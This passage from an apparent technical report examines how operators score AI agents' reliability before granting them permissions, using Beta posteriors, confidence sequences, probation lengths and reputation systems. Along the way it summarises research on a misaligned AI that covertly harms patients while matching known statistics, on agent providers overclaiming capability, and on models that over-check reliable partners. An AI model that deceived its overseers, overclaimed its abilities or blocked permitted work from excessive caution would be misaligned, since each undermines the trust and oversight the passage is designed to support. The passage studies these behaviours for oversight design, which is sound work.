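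Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025), in *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, apply the principle to neural-network forecasts of stock returns. They show that an investor who follows it stays out of a stock when its average return is uncertain enough. In their data, the resulting portfolios had higher returns relative to risk than portfolios that ignored the uncertainty. This is some evidence for the rule in a noisy setting, although part of the benefit may come from correcting the highest forecasts among many stocks, which tend to be too high. An operator faces the same problem when choosing among many applicants, but not when deciding about a single agent.

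Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Research since Ellsberg's work in 1961 has found that people tend to prefer known odds even when the unknown ones seem equally good (Bäuerle and MacKay, 2026, *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*). An operator who fully trusts a prior doesn't need this preference, because averaging over the posterior already gives a single probability of success, but one who doubts the prior has a better reason for it.

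Such doubts matter most when the record is short. Suppose two managers at the shop each start with a prior worth ten imaginary tasks. The optimist's prior has nine successes and one failure, and the sceptic's has five of each. For the agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks, the optimist's posterior mean is 0.95 and the sceptic's is 0.75. For the agent with 90 successes in 100 tasks, the means are 0.90 and 0.86. If the managers cannot settle their disagreement, they have good reason to be more careful with the ten-task agent.

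This argument does not support a penalty of k standard deviations either. The managers' disagreement is smaller by a factor of 5.5 for the hundred-task agent than for the ten-task agent, but the posterior standard deviation is smaller by a factor of only 2.5. For long records, the disagreement is inversely proportional to the number of tasks, while the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. A value of k that suits new agents therefore overstates how much an established agent's estimate depends on the prior.

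Bäuerle and MacKay study a less extreme form of ambiguity aversion. Their investor splits the variance of a payoff into a part due to luck and a part due to the unknown parameter, and gives the second part more weight. With equal weights, the investor is an ordinary Bayesian. In the refund example, doubling the weight on unknown reliability raises the eight-task agent's total from 90 to 172 and the 998-task agent's from 9.9 to 10.8. Uncertainty about reliability then counts against an agent even for a single refund, but the penalty still applies to the variance. One reason to use this approach is that planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic, because it ignores how likely each case is.

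An apparent preference for caution can also be a belief about whether the agent is aligned. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a designer who decides which facts about patients to show to an AI that recommends treatment. An aligned AI uses the facts to find the patients who need treatment, while a misaligned one uses them to do as much harm as it can without contradicting the statistics the designer already has. The designer gives weight α to the worst outcome and 1 − α to the best.

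If 30% of patients need the treatment, and each correct treatment is worth 1 and each unnecessary one −1, fully trusting the AI yields a payoff between −0.3 and 0.3. With weight α on the worst case, this is worth 0.3(1 − 2α), so the designer should trust the AI fully when α is below one half and not at all when it is above. Partial reliance can be best when between one third and two thirds of a group need treatment, because a misaligned AI then has more ways to mislead. Fudenberg and Liang point out that α can also be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. On that reading, the designer considers bad outcomes likely but is not especially averse to them.

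### When newcomers come from a weaker pool

An operator may distrust unproven agents because they are worse on average. That is a reason to lower the mean of the prior, but it does not by itself justify penalizing its spread.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives an economic explanation for why the pool of agents might be weak. Protocols such as MCP and A2A let a provider advertise an agent's skills but have no field for how often the agent performs them correctly. Callers who cannot tell good agents from bad ones can only give them all the same average level of trust. Making an agent reliable costs money and does not bring in more business, so providers stop paying for it or leave, and the average falls. Akerlof described the same process in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970).

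Mittal simulated a market in which reliable providers succeeded at 92% of tasks and unreliable ones at 55%. Half the providers were reliable at the start, but within a few rounds almost none were. The simulation used no real agents, and Mittal chose the success rates. It therefore shows how reliable providers could become rare, but doesn't measure how bad actual agent registries are.

The same two figures show how a penalty can count one suspicion twice, since a newcomer's mean already reflects how many newcomers are reliable. The mean is 0.735 if half of them are reliable and 0.587 if only one in ten is. Ten straight successes almost remove the difference, because an unreliable agent has only a 0.25% chance of achieving them.

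| Share of newcomers that are reliable | Mean before any tasks | Mean after 10 of 10 | Lower-bound score after 10 of 10, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.735 | 0.918 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.587 | 0.902 | 0.74 |

Coming from the weaker pool lowers the agent's mean by 0.016 and its lower-bound score by 0.121. For a risk-neutral operator, the change in the mean already accounts for all the information the pool provides about the agent. The posterior is wider because of the same suspicion, so subtracting a penalty for its width counts that suspicion twice. An operator whose losses rise steeply may have good reason to penalize the spread, but the size of the penalty should depend on those losses. A uniform prior is already pessimistic, since its mean of 0.5 is lower than the reliability of even the bad agents in the simulation.

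A penalty also affects which providers take part. In Mittal's model, reliable providers leave if the trust they receive is worth less to them than their alternatives. Giving newcomers less trust than the average agent deserves makes this more likely. On the other hand, a low starting score makes an established record valuable, which discourages a provider from misbehaving and returning under a new name. Mittal estimates the future benefits that a provider loses when callers catch it overclaiming at roughly

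δ/(1 − δ) × q × g

where g is the benefit per period of appearing reliable, q is the chance of detection per period, and δ is the present value of one unit of benefit in the next period. If δ is 0.95 and q is 0.1, the loss is 1.9g, which is more than one period's gain from overclaiming. A low prior mean would make new identities unattractive in the same way, without a separate penalty on the spread.

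Mittal proposes a layer on top of MCP and A2A in which providers publish evidence of their agents' reliability, callers test agents before trusting them, and a shared record tracks each agent's results. The tests can include tasks whose answers the callers already know. Testing separates good providers from bad ones if a bad provider would lose more by faking competence than it would gain by overclaiming. In the simulation, average reliability rose from about 0.65 to 0.92 once this condition held. Such tests give the operator evidence about the particular agent, whereas a penalty for uncertainty lowers the scores of good and bad newcomers alike.

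### The cost of too much caution

The refund rule assumes that refusing permission costs the shop only the $2 it could have saved. If refusing also does harm worth D, for example by keeping a customer waiting, the shop should permit the refund when the mean exceeds (L − D)/(L + G). If D is $3, the required mean falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

*Trust Between AI Agents* tested language models in a game where doing nothing is dangerous. Four agents try to escape a room by entering a four-part password, and each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see who has endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to check another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers,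 one agent dies at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

In each run, one model played three of the agents and a script played the fourth. In one scenario the scripted agent was always right, and in the other five it gave wrong answers in one to three games. The study measured trust by comparing how often the same model checked puzzles with and without memory of earlier games.

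| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a reliable partner | Score with a reliable partner | Scores in the five failure scenarios | Share of deaths because nobody volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 3.80 | 2.60–3.26 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.39 | 2.35–2.98 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.08 | 2.40–2.86 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.44 | 2.09–2.54 | 78% |
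| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.79 | 1.86–2.57 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 0.86 | 0.69–1.17 | 99% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking a partner that had never been wrong, and it had the lowest score in every scenario. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of its deaths came from rounds when nobody volunteered and 1% from wrong passwords. Its survival rate was 44%, compared with 74–84% for the other models.

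The experiment shows that constant checking can be worse than occasional misplaced trust, but the game's rules make this result likely because an agent dies whenever the team hesitates. The samples were also small, with ten runs for each failure scenario and five for the scenario without failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash may differ from the other models in ways unrelated to trust. More trust did not always lead to a better score. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking only a little but scored higher than both Claude models when the partner was reliable, perhaps because it checked little to begin with. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched the best score with a reliable partner but came second to last in four of the five failure scenarios.

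In the refund shop, a person can approve a request when the agent may not, so caution mostly takes up staff time and delays refunds. An agent that never fails reaches a posterior mean of 0.95 after 18 tasks, but needs 58 tasks to reach a lower-bound score of 0.95 with k = 2. Someone has to check the 40 tasks in between. If the shop withholds those tasks instead of supervising them, the agent cannot build the record it needs to qualify.

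## How k is chosen

When k = 2, an agent with a flawless record has about a 5% chance of being less reliable than its score. An operator might expect about 2.3%, which is the probability of falling more than two standard deviations below the mean on a bell curve, but a good agent's posterior does not have that shape.

### k as a tail probability

The table gives the chance that an agent's true reliability is below its raw score, before negative scores are set to zero.

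| Posterior | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Long flawless record | 13.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Worst case for any distribution | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The middle row follows from the Beta posterior. After s successes and no failures, a is s + 1 and b is 1, and the probability that reliability is below any value x is xᵃ. The mean is a/(a + 1), which falls short of 1 by 1/(a + 1). The standard deviation is almost the same size:

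standard deviation = 1/(a + 1) × √( a/(a + 2) ) ≈ 1/(a + 1)

The score therefore lies about (1 + k)/(a + 1) below 1, and the chance that reliability is lower still is

( 1 − (1 + k)/(a + 1) )ᵃ ≈ e^−(1 + k)

because (1 − c/n)ⁿ approaches e^−c as n grows. The approximation is already close for the agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks, whose exact figure at k = 2 is 5.1%.

A longer flawless record does not bring the figure closer to 2.3%. The posterior gets narrower but keeps its shape, with most of the probability close to 1 and a long tail below. Failures make it more like a bell curve. The chance is 3.4% for the agent with 90 successes in 100 tasks and 2.7% for one with 900 in 1,000. The usual reading is therefore least accurate for the agents an operator most wants to promote, and it gets worse as k rises. At k = 3, the true chance for a flawless record is about 14 times the bell curve value.

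The bottom row comes from Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation. Let Z be the number of standard deviations by which an agent's reliability falls below its mean, so that Z averages 0 and Z² averages 1. Whenever Z is at least k, the fraction (1 + kZ)/(1 + k²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The probability of this happening can't exceed the average of the square:

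P(Z ≥ k) ≤ average of (1 + kZ)² / (1 + k²)² = 1/(1 + k²)

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives this proof and shows that a distribution with only two possible values reaches the bound. This could happen when an operator is unsure which of two models an agent runs. If there is a 20% chance of a model with reliability 0.80 and an 80% chance of one with reliability 0.95, the mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.06. With k = 2 the score is 0.80, and there is a 20% chance that the agent's reliability is no higher than that.

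For distributions with a single peak, Ion and colleagues prove a bound that is 4/9 as large when k is 2 or 3, giving 8.9% and 4.4% respectively. Every Beta posterior that starts from a uniform prior has at most one peak, so these are the relevant limits for success-or-failure records.

### k as a length of probation

An operator may find k easier to judge as the number of tasks a newcomer must complete before it qualifies. Setting the score of a flawless record equal to the threshold gives

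flawless tasks needed ≈ (1 + k)/(1 − threshold) − 2

| Threshold | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8 | 18 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 38 | 58 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 198 | 298 | 398 |

Each unit of k requires about 1/(1 − threshold) more tasks, which is 20 at a threshold of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The same k therefore requires five times as many additional tasks for a permission with the 0.99 threshold.

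For agents with no failures, raising k has the same effect as raising the threshold. A threshold of 0.95 with k = 2 requires 58 tasks, and so does a threshold of 0.983 with k = 0. But an agent with one failure needs 94 tasks in total under the first rule and 118 under the second, and an agent with two failures needs 127 and 178. Raising k increases the number of tasks an agent of a given quality needs to qualify, whereas raising the threshold also increases the quality required. For example, an agent that succeeds in exactly 96% of its tasks qualifies under the first rule after about 1,700 tasks but never qualifies under the second.

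### k as a false-admission rate

Probation protects the operator because weak agents rarely complete it without a failure. An agent with reliability 0.90 has a 15% chance of succeeding 18 times in a row, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding 58 times. At a threshold of 0.95, raising k by 1 multiplies this agent's chance of completing probation without a failure by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. For an agent with reliability 0.99, the factor is 0.82.

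Suppose 1,000 agents apply, 100 with a reliability of 0.99 and 900 with a reliability of 0.90. The operator admits every agent that completes probation without a failure.

| k | Tasks | Good agents admitted | Weak agents admitted | Weak share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 83 | 135 | 62% |
| 1 | 38 | 68 | 16 | 19% |
| 2 | 58 | 56 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 78 | 46 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

Raising k from 0 to 1 removes nearly 120 weak agents and delays 15 good ones. Raising it from 2 to 3 removes about two weak agents and delays ten good ones. Whether the last increase is worthwhile depends on how much damage a weak agent can do before the operator notices.

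An unreliable agent may hold the permission only briefly if the operator detects failures quickly and keeps scoring agents after admission. A failure on the 59th task lowers an agent's score from 0.951 to 0.922, so it loses the permission. An agent with a reliability of 0.90 would, on average, first fail on its tenth task after gaining the permission.

### Checking after every task

The admission table assumes one check at the end of a fixed probation. In practice, an operator usually recalculates the score after every task and lets an agent continue after a failure. When k is 2, an agent with a reliability of exactly 0.95 has a 5.1% chance of reaching a score of 0.95 at its 58th task. If it doesn't, it can still qualify at task 94 with one failure or at task 127 with two. Its total chance of qualifying by task 127 is 9.1%.

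However large k is, an agent that works forever will at some point have a score above its true reliability, provided that reliability is strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which a running success rate repeatedly rises above the true rate by almost √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations, where n is the number of tasks. That quantity eventually passes any fixed k, but it grows very slowly, from 2.0 after 1,000 tasks to 2.3 after a million, so in practice most of these overestimates come from luck early in the record.

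*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the sample size is chosen in advance, and that deciding when to stop by peeking at the data is known as *p*-hacking. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops an alternative called a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability, so an operator can check it after every task and stop at any time.

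A simple confidence sequence for success-or-failure outcomes uses the uniform prior as a bet against each possible reliability r. After s successes and f failures, compute

ratio = average of pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ over all p from 0 to 1, divided by rˢ(1 − r)ᶠ

Before any tasks, the ratio is 1. Let m be the current posterior mean. A success multiplies the ratio by m/r and a failure multiplies it by (1 − m)/(1 − r). If r is the agent's true reliability, success and failure have probabilities r and 1 − r, so the average multiplier is m + (1 − m) = 1. The ratio then behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. By Ville's inequality, such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The operator can therefore rule out any r whose ratio has reached 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever ruling out the true one.

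For a flawless record, the average in the numerator is 1/(s + 1). The operator can rule out reliabilities of 0.95 and below once (s + 1) × 0.95ˢ is at most 1/20, which first happens at 158 tasks. A single planned check at the same 5% level, using the Clopper–Pearson limit, requires 59 tasks. The lower-bound score would require k = 7 to make a flawless agent wait for 158 tasks.

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate of this kind on real robots. Each robot collects noisy readings of whether a communication link is genuine, and uses the link only when the lower end of a confidence sequence for the average reading exceeds one half. Five honest robots tried to agree on a heading while three malicious ones posed as nine robots. The table shows averages over 35 recorded trials, where γ is the permitted chance of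 ever trusting a bad link.

| Rule | Readings per link until every link is classified correctly | Times per trial that a bad link was trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequence, γ = 0.20 | 29.2 | 0 |
| Confidence sequence, γ = 0.05 | 40.3 | 0 |
| Confidence sequence, γ = 0.01 | 51.1 | 0 |
| Earlier method without a guarantee at every step | 24.2 | 70.3 |

The earlier method settled on the right links soonest, but it trusted bad links along the way, and the robots ended up with an unsafe heading in every trial. Making the guarantee twenty times stricter, from 20% to 1%, lengthened the wait by only 75%. Kaminsky and colleagues assume that each link stays good or bad throughout, which would not hold for an agent whose reliability changes. They leave attacks that start or stop midway as an open problem.

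### Testing many candidates

More errors arise when an operator repeatedly chooses among candidates, as when the self-modifying agents in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* test every change on one fixed benchmark. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck, and each round gives luck another chance to affect the choice. Later candidates also adapt to earlier results on the benchmark, and ordinary corrections for multiple tests don't account for this adaptation.

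The method in that paper, REUSE, divides one error budget α among all the comparisons that could arise. It gives the search only accept-or-reject decisions, so the number of possible histories is finite and the method can count them. With K candidates per round, a comparison in round t after p promotions gets the error level

α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹ ]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. If α is 5% and K is 8, the level is 0.16% in the first round, and about two in a billion in the tenth round after two promotions. On a bell curve, these correspond to k of about 3.0 and 5.9. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also reduces the permitted error as rounds go by, and judges each change with a confidence sequence.

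In the REUSE experiments, a language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, with 30 runs at each of two benchmark sizes. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the competing rules, compared with none under REUSE. REUSE's strictness had little effect on final performance, which was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. However, the benchmarks had 2,000 and 10,000 examples, far more than most operators have for a new agent.

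### Empirical-Bernstein bounds

Some operators grade tasks on a scale instead of recording success or failure, and a Beta posterior no longer applies directly. An empirical-Bernstein bound works for any independent scores between 0 and 1 from the same distribution. It resembles the lower-bound score, but adds a second penalty. In the version by Maurer and Pontil that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states, the true average is above

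observed average − √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where v is the sample variance. The first penalty is a multiple of the estimated standard deviation of the average, with k = √(2 ln(2/δ)), or 2.7 for δ = 5%. The second depends only on the number of tasks. It ensures that even a flawless record incurs a penalty.

Because the bound assumes so little, it requires a longer probation. At δ = 5%, a flawless agent needs 174 tasks to reach 0.95, even with a single planned check. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the observed variance, the agent needs 600. For success-or-failure outcomes, it needs only 59 under the exact bound, so an operator with such records has little reason to use either of the others.

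*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far practice can be from these bounds. It describes agents that draw lessons from past tasks and test each lesson before storing it. The tests check whether a lesson helps on similar tasks, whether it holds up on hard cases designed to expose overgeneralisation, and whether it damages performance on tasks the agent could already do. The paper's theory uses empirical-Bernstein bounds for gains and damage, and a separate bound for the failure rate on the hard cases.

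The gate as run uses plain averages. It accepts a lesson if the gain is at least 0.03 on 8 test cases, the failure rate is at most 5% on 16 hard cases, and the damage is at most 0.01 on 16 cases. One failure in 16 is already 6.25%, so a lesson must pass all 16 hard cases. A lesson with a true failure rate of 10% would pass them all with a probability of 19%. If the gate used the bounds instead, it would reject every lesson. For a single candidate at a 5% error level, the second penalty on the gain is 2.46 with eight cases, which exceeds the largest possible gain of 1. Zero failures in 16 would only show that the failure rate is below about 31%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 158 hard cases per lesson.

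Tang and colleagues found that leaving out the hard cases raised the share of stored lessons that were harmful from 3.6% to 10.6%. This supports testing lessons on hard cases, but the experiment didn't test a margin for uncertainty. They also calculate a failure score with a penalty proportional to 1/√n, but use it only for analysis.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would say the operator can look at the record as often as they like. The posterior depends on the record only through pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, which is the same whether the operator planned 58 tasks or was prepared to stop at any earlier point. If applicants' reliabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 4.8% of those with 58 successes in 58 tasks have a reliability below 0.95, regardless of how many times the operator checked.

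This is consistent with the rising error rate for repeated checks. A confidence sequence limits the chance that one particular agent, such as a borderline one, ever passes wrongly, whereas the posterior estimates what share of the agents that pass are unsuitable. Checking more often lets through more borderline agents but also more good ones. Choosing the best agents from a large pool likewise requires no correction, because the prior already accounts for how rare good agents are.

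All of this depends on the prior being right. If all 1,000 applicants had a reliability of 0.90, about two would complete 58 tasks without a failure, and each would have a posterior mean of 0.983. In the earlier example, where 100 of the 1,000 applicants were good, 3% of those admitted at k = 2 were weak. If only ten were good, the weak share would be 28%, and k = 3 would reduce it to about 5%. A larger k can partly make up for an overoptimistic prior, but an operator needs to know something about the pool to decide how much larger it should be.

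*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared interval methods on simulated test results. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval, the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Beta posterior intervals and Wilson intervals did much better, even with only three questions. But the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform prior that the Beta posterior assumes, which guarantees that the Beta intervals have correct coverage on average, so the results support the choice of formula more than the choice of prior.

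### Setting k in practice

The easiest way to choose k is to use a conventional value such as two or three. TrueSkill used three. Agent frameworks often set the equivalent of k without mentioning standard deviations. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) requires verified performance over a minimum number of review cycles, which sets the length of probation directly. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) subtracts no margin. Its rule promotes an agent on a skill if people had to correct few enough of its recent outputs, the correction rate was lower than it was three review windows earlier, and a person approves. Taken literally, this rule cannot promote an agent that never needs correction, because that agent's correction rate cannot fall. The paper's pilot measured output quality and did not test whether the promotion rule picks reliable agents.

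Researchers can at least test how sensitive a system is to values chosen by convention. *AgentCap* varied its starting trust, penalties, recovery rate and thresholds one at a time, in 23 configurations. Depending on the configuration, the system isolated an agent after 1 to 10 anomalies, so the settings greatly affect how quickly an agent loses authority. The system always allowed the legitimate request in each trial, but testing only one per trial gives little evidence of how much useful work a strict setting would block.

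An operator who can estimate losses has a more principled method. Suppose that admitting an agent below the required reliability costs R times as much as turning away one that meets it. Admission is then the cheaper choice when the chance of a shortfall is below 1/(1 + R). For a flawless record, setting e^−(1 + k) equal to this limit gives

k = ln(1 + R) − 1

This k is 2.0 when R is 19 and 3.6 when R is 99. A normal posterior would give 1.6 and 2.3. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) uses Cantelli's inequality to derive the multiplier √((1 − α)/α) for a tolerated tail probability α, which gives 4.4 and 9.9. Because the right k depends on the shape of the posterior, an operator who knows R should use the lower quantile, which applies the same limit to every record. The calculation also assumes that every shortfall is equally bad. It follows from its assumptions, but none of the agent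 systems described here estimates R from data.

For severe actions, raising the threshold usually makes more sense than raising k. At a threshold of 0.95, going from k = 2 to k = 3 adds 20 tasks to probation and still admits agents that fail one time in twenty. Raising the threshold to 0.99 adds 240 tasks and requires an agent to fail at most one time in a hundred. *AgentCap* uses separate thresholds for different permissions. Under its default settings, an agent loses permission to write data after two consecutive anomalies and all its permissions after three. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, instead varies the kind of evidence required. An agent that only suggests code needs none, while one that merges and deploys code without supervision needs a signed record of where each piece of code came from and independently verified results. These designs are reasonable, but neither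 source compares them with a single rule for all actions.

Back-testing on logged outcomes is the only one of these methods that checks k against what agents did. The operator replays old records, notes when each agent would have qualified under each candidate k, and checks how the agent performed afterwards. The smallest k with an acceptable later failure rate is the natural choice. Tang and colleagues similarly tuned their three acceptance limits on a development set. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses held-out data to choose 15 candidate confidence levels at which a language model might act on its answer. It then tracks each level with a betting ratio like the one above, so that its error-rate control stays valid during use.

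Back-testing needs a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of admitted agents are unsuitable, an operator would need 59 admitted agents in a row to prove suitable, each with a later record long enough to show it. The logs also cover only the tasks that agents were allowed to do, and their accuracy depends on the people who judged the outcomes. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can mean that reviewers have stopped looking carefully, and recommend occasionally planting known errors to check. The operator should also choose k on one part of the log and test it on another, because a k chosen for its good results on one set of records will tend to do worse on new ones.

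## Bayesian reputation systems

The lower-bound score is one way to summarise a Bayesian posterior. Most Bayesian reputation systems build the same kind of posterior from the same counts but use a different summary, usually the mean. An operator can switch between the two summaries without collecting new data, because only the last step of the calculation changes.

### The Beta reputation system

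Jøsang and Ismail introduced the Beta reputation system in 2002 for electronic markets, where buyers rate sellers they may never deal with again. From counts of positive feedback r and negative feedback s, the system forms the same Beta posterior as the lower-bound score does under a uniform prior. It reports the mean, which Jøsang and Ismail also rescale to run from −1 to 1:

rating = 2 × mean − 1 = (r − s) / (r + s + 2)

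The refund agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks has a rating of 0.83, and the one with 90 in 100 has 0.78. The ten-task agent ranks first, as it does on the plain mean, because rescaling never changes a ranking. An agent with 50 successes in 100 tasks gets a rating of 0, the same as an agent with no record, an ambiguity that Marsh's trust value also had.

Feedback can be fractional, so a mediocre result might count as 0.6 of a success and 0.4 of a failure. The system can also pool feedback from several raters by adding their counts, which works if each rater reports on different tasks. If two managers report the same ten refunds, the system records 20 successes, and the agent's mean rises from 0.917 to 0.955. Its lower-bound score with k = 2 rises further, from 0.76 to 0.87, because double counting also makes the posterior too narrow. An operator who uses a lower bound therefore has more reason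 to check pooled feedback for duplicates.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which Jøsang also developed, keeps the amount of evidence visible by reporting three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is the weight of the prior. An agent with no record has an uncertainty of 1, while the agent with 50 successes in 100 tasks has a belief and a disbelief of 0.49 each and an uncertainty of 0.02. A fourth number, the base rate, is the success rate expected of an agent before any evidence. The posterior mean is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of one half, it equals the mean under a uniform prior.

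Belief alone is already a cautious score, because it counts all uncertainty as failure. It is 0.83 for the ten-task agent and 0.88 for the hundred-task agent, so it ranks them in the same order as the lower-bound score. A flawless agent needs 38 tasks to reach a belief of 0.95, the same number it needs for a lower-bound score of 0.95 with k = 1.

The three numbers are most useful when evidence arrives second-hand. Suppose another shop reports that an agent succeeded in 90 of 100 tasks, and the refund shop has found that shop's reports accurate 10 times out of 10. The refund shop's belief in the reports is 0.83. Subjective logic multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by this figure and assigns the rest to uncertainty:

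belief = 0.83 × 0.88 = 0.74

disbelief = 0.83 × 0.10 = 0.08

uncertainty = 1 − 0.74 − 0.08 = 0.18

About nine tasks of first-hand experience would also leave an uncertainty of 0.18, so the hundred reported tasks count for little more than nine observed ones. The agent's lower-bound score with k = 2 is therefore 0.61 instead of 0.83. Such a large discount makes sense because a wrong report could be wrong about all hundred tasks at once.

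### Certainty and confidence

In subjective logic, uncertainty depends only on the number of outcomes, regardless of whether they agree. Wang and Singh, in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems* (2007), argue that conflicting evidence should also reduce certainty. They measure how far the posterior has moved from a uniform distribution. If f(p) is the posterior density at reliability p, then

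certainty = ½ × the integral of |f(p) − 1| over p from 0 to 1

The uniform density is 1 everywhere, so certainty is 0 before any evidence. Certainty approaches 1 as the posterior narrows. For the ten-task agent, f(p) is 11p¹⁰, which exceeds 1 when p is above 0.787. The probability that p is above that point is 92.8% under the posterior and 21.3% under the uniform distribution. The difference, 0.72, is the certainty.

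| Record | Mean | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Wang and Singh's certainty | Lower-bound score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.83, 0, 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.88, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The two agents with a hundred tasks each have the same uncertainty in subjective logic but different certainties under Wang and Singh's measure. A new outcome can also lower both uncertainty and certainty. If the ten-task agent fails its next task, its uncertainty falls from 0.17 to 0.15 because there is one more outcome, while its certainty falls from 0.72 to 0.62. The standard deviation rises as Wang and Singh's certainty falls, because the failure widens the posterior.

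An operator deciding how much authority to give an agent has to use certainty together with the mean. The agent with 50 successes in 100 tasks has a slightly higher certainty than the ten-task agent, but its record is fairly conclusive evidence that it is unfit to pay out refunds.

*Confidence as a Means to Assess the Accuracy of Trust Values* (Kiefhaber et al., 2012) takes this approach, pairing the trust value with a confidence value based on the number, age and variance of experiences. If all the experiences are equally recent, the ten-task agent scores poorly on number but perfectly on variance, because its outcomes were all the same. The agent with 50 successes in 100 tasks scores well on number but poorly on variance. The variance component has the same weakness as the false standard deviation of zero after a single success, since one experience has no variance, so the number component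 has to compensate.

With two values, an operator can test an unqualified agent further if confidence is low, or reject it if trust is low and confidence is high. This difference is hidden when a newcomer and an agent that has failed repeatedly both have a lower-bound score of zero. But two values need two thresholds, and a very good result on one cannot make up for a near miss on the other. If the shop required a mean of 0.90 and a certainty of 0.80, a flawless agent would reach the required mean after 8 tasks but would need 18 to reach the required certainty.

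### A sceptical prior or a penalty

An operator can also be cautious by choosing a pessimistic prior and using the posterior mean as the trust score. The belief value in subjective logic is an example, since it equals the posterior mean under a prior of two imaginary failures and no successes.

For flawless records, a pessimistic prior can have almost the same effect as a penalty. With a uniform prior, the lower-bound score after s straight successes is about (1 + k)/(s + 2) below 1. If the prior instead has one imaginary success and 1 + k imaginary failures, the mean is (1 + k)/(s + 2 + k) below 1. For k = 2, this prior is Beta(1, 3), and a flawless agent reaches a mean of 0.95 after 56 tasks, compared with 58 for the lower-bound score.

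| Record | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, Beta(1, 3) prior | Lower-bound score, uniform prior, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.917 | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.892 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.880 |

The two methods behave differently once a record contains failures, because a prior's influence shrinks faster than the standard deviation as the number of tasks grows. For the agents that succeed 90% of the time, the mean under the sceptical prior is 0.025 below the success rate after 100 tasks and 0.003 below it after 1,000. The lower-bound score is 0.069 below the success rate after 100 tasks and 0.020 below it after 1,000.

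This matters most for agents slightly above the threshold. An agent that succeeds in exactly 96% of its tasks reaches 0.95 after about 280 tasks under the sceptical prior and about 1,700 under the penalty. The longer wait protects against agents below the threshold. An agent with a reliability of 0.94 has an 8.5% chance of passing a check at 280 tasks under the sceptical prior and a 0.5% chance under the penalty.

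The sceptical prior may also be inaccurate. A Beta(1, 3) prior implies that the average newcomer succeeds at one task in four, which few operators would believe about agents they are willing to test. If the operator uses the same posterior to forecast how many refunds a newcomer will get wrong, the forecast will be far too high. A penalty changes the decision without affecting the forecast.

### Priors borrowed from similar agents

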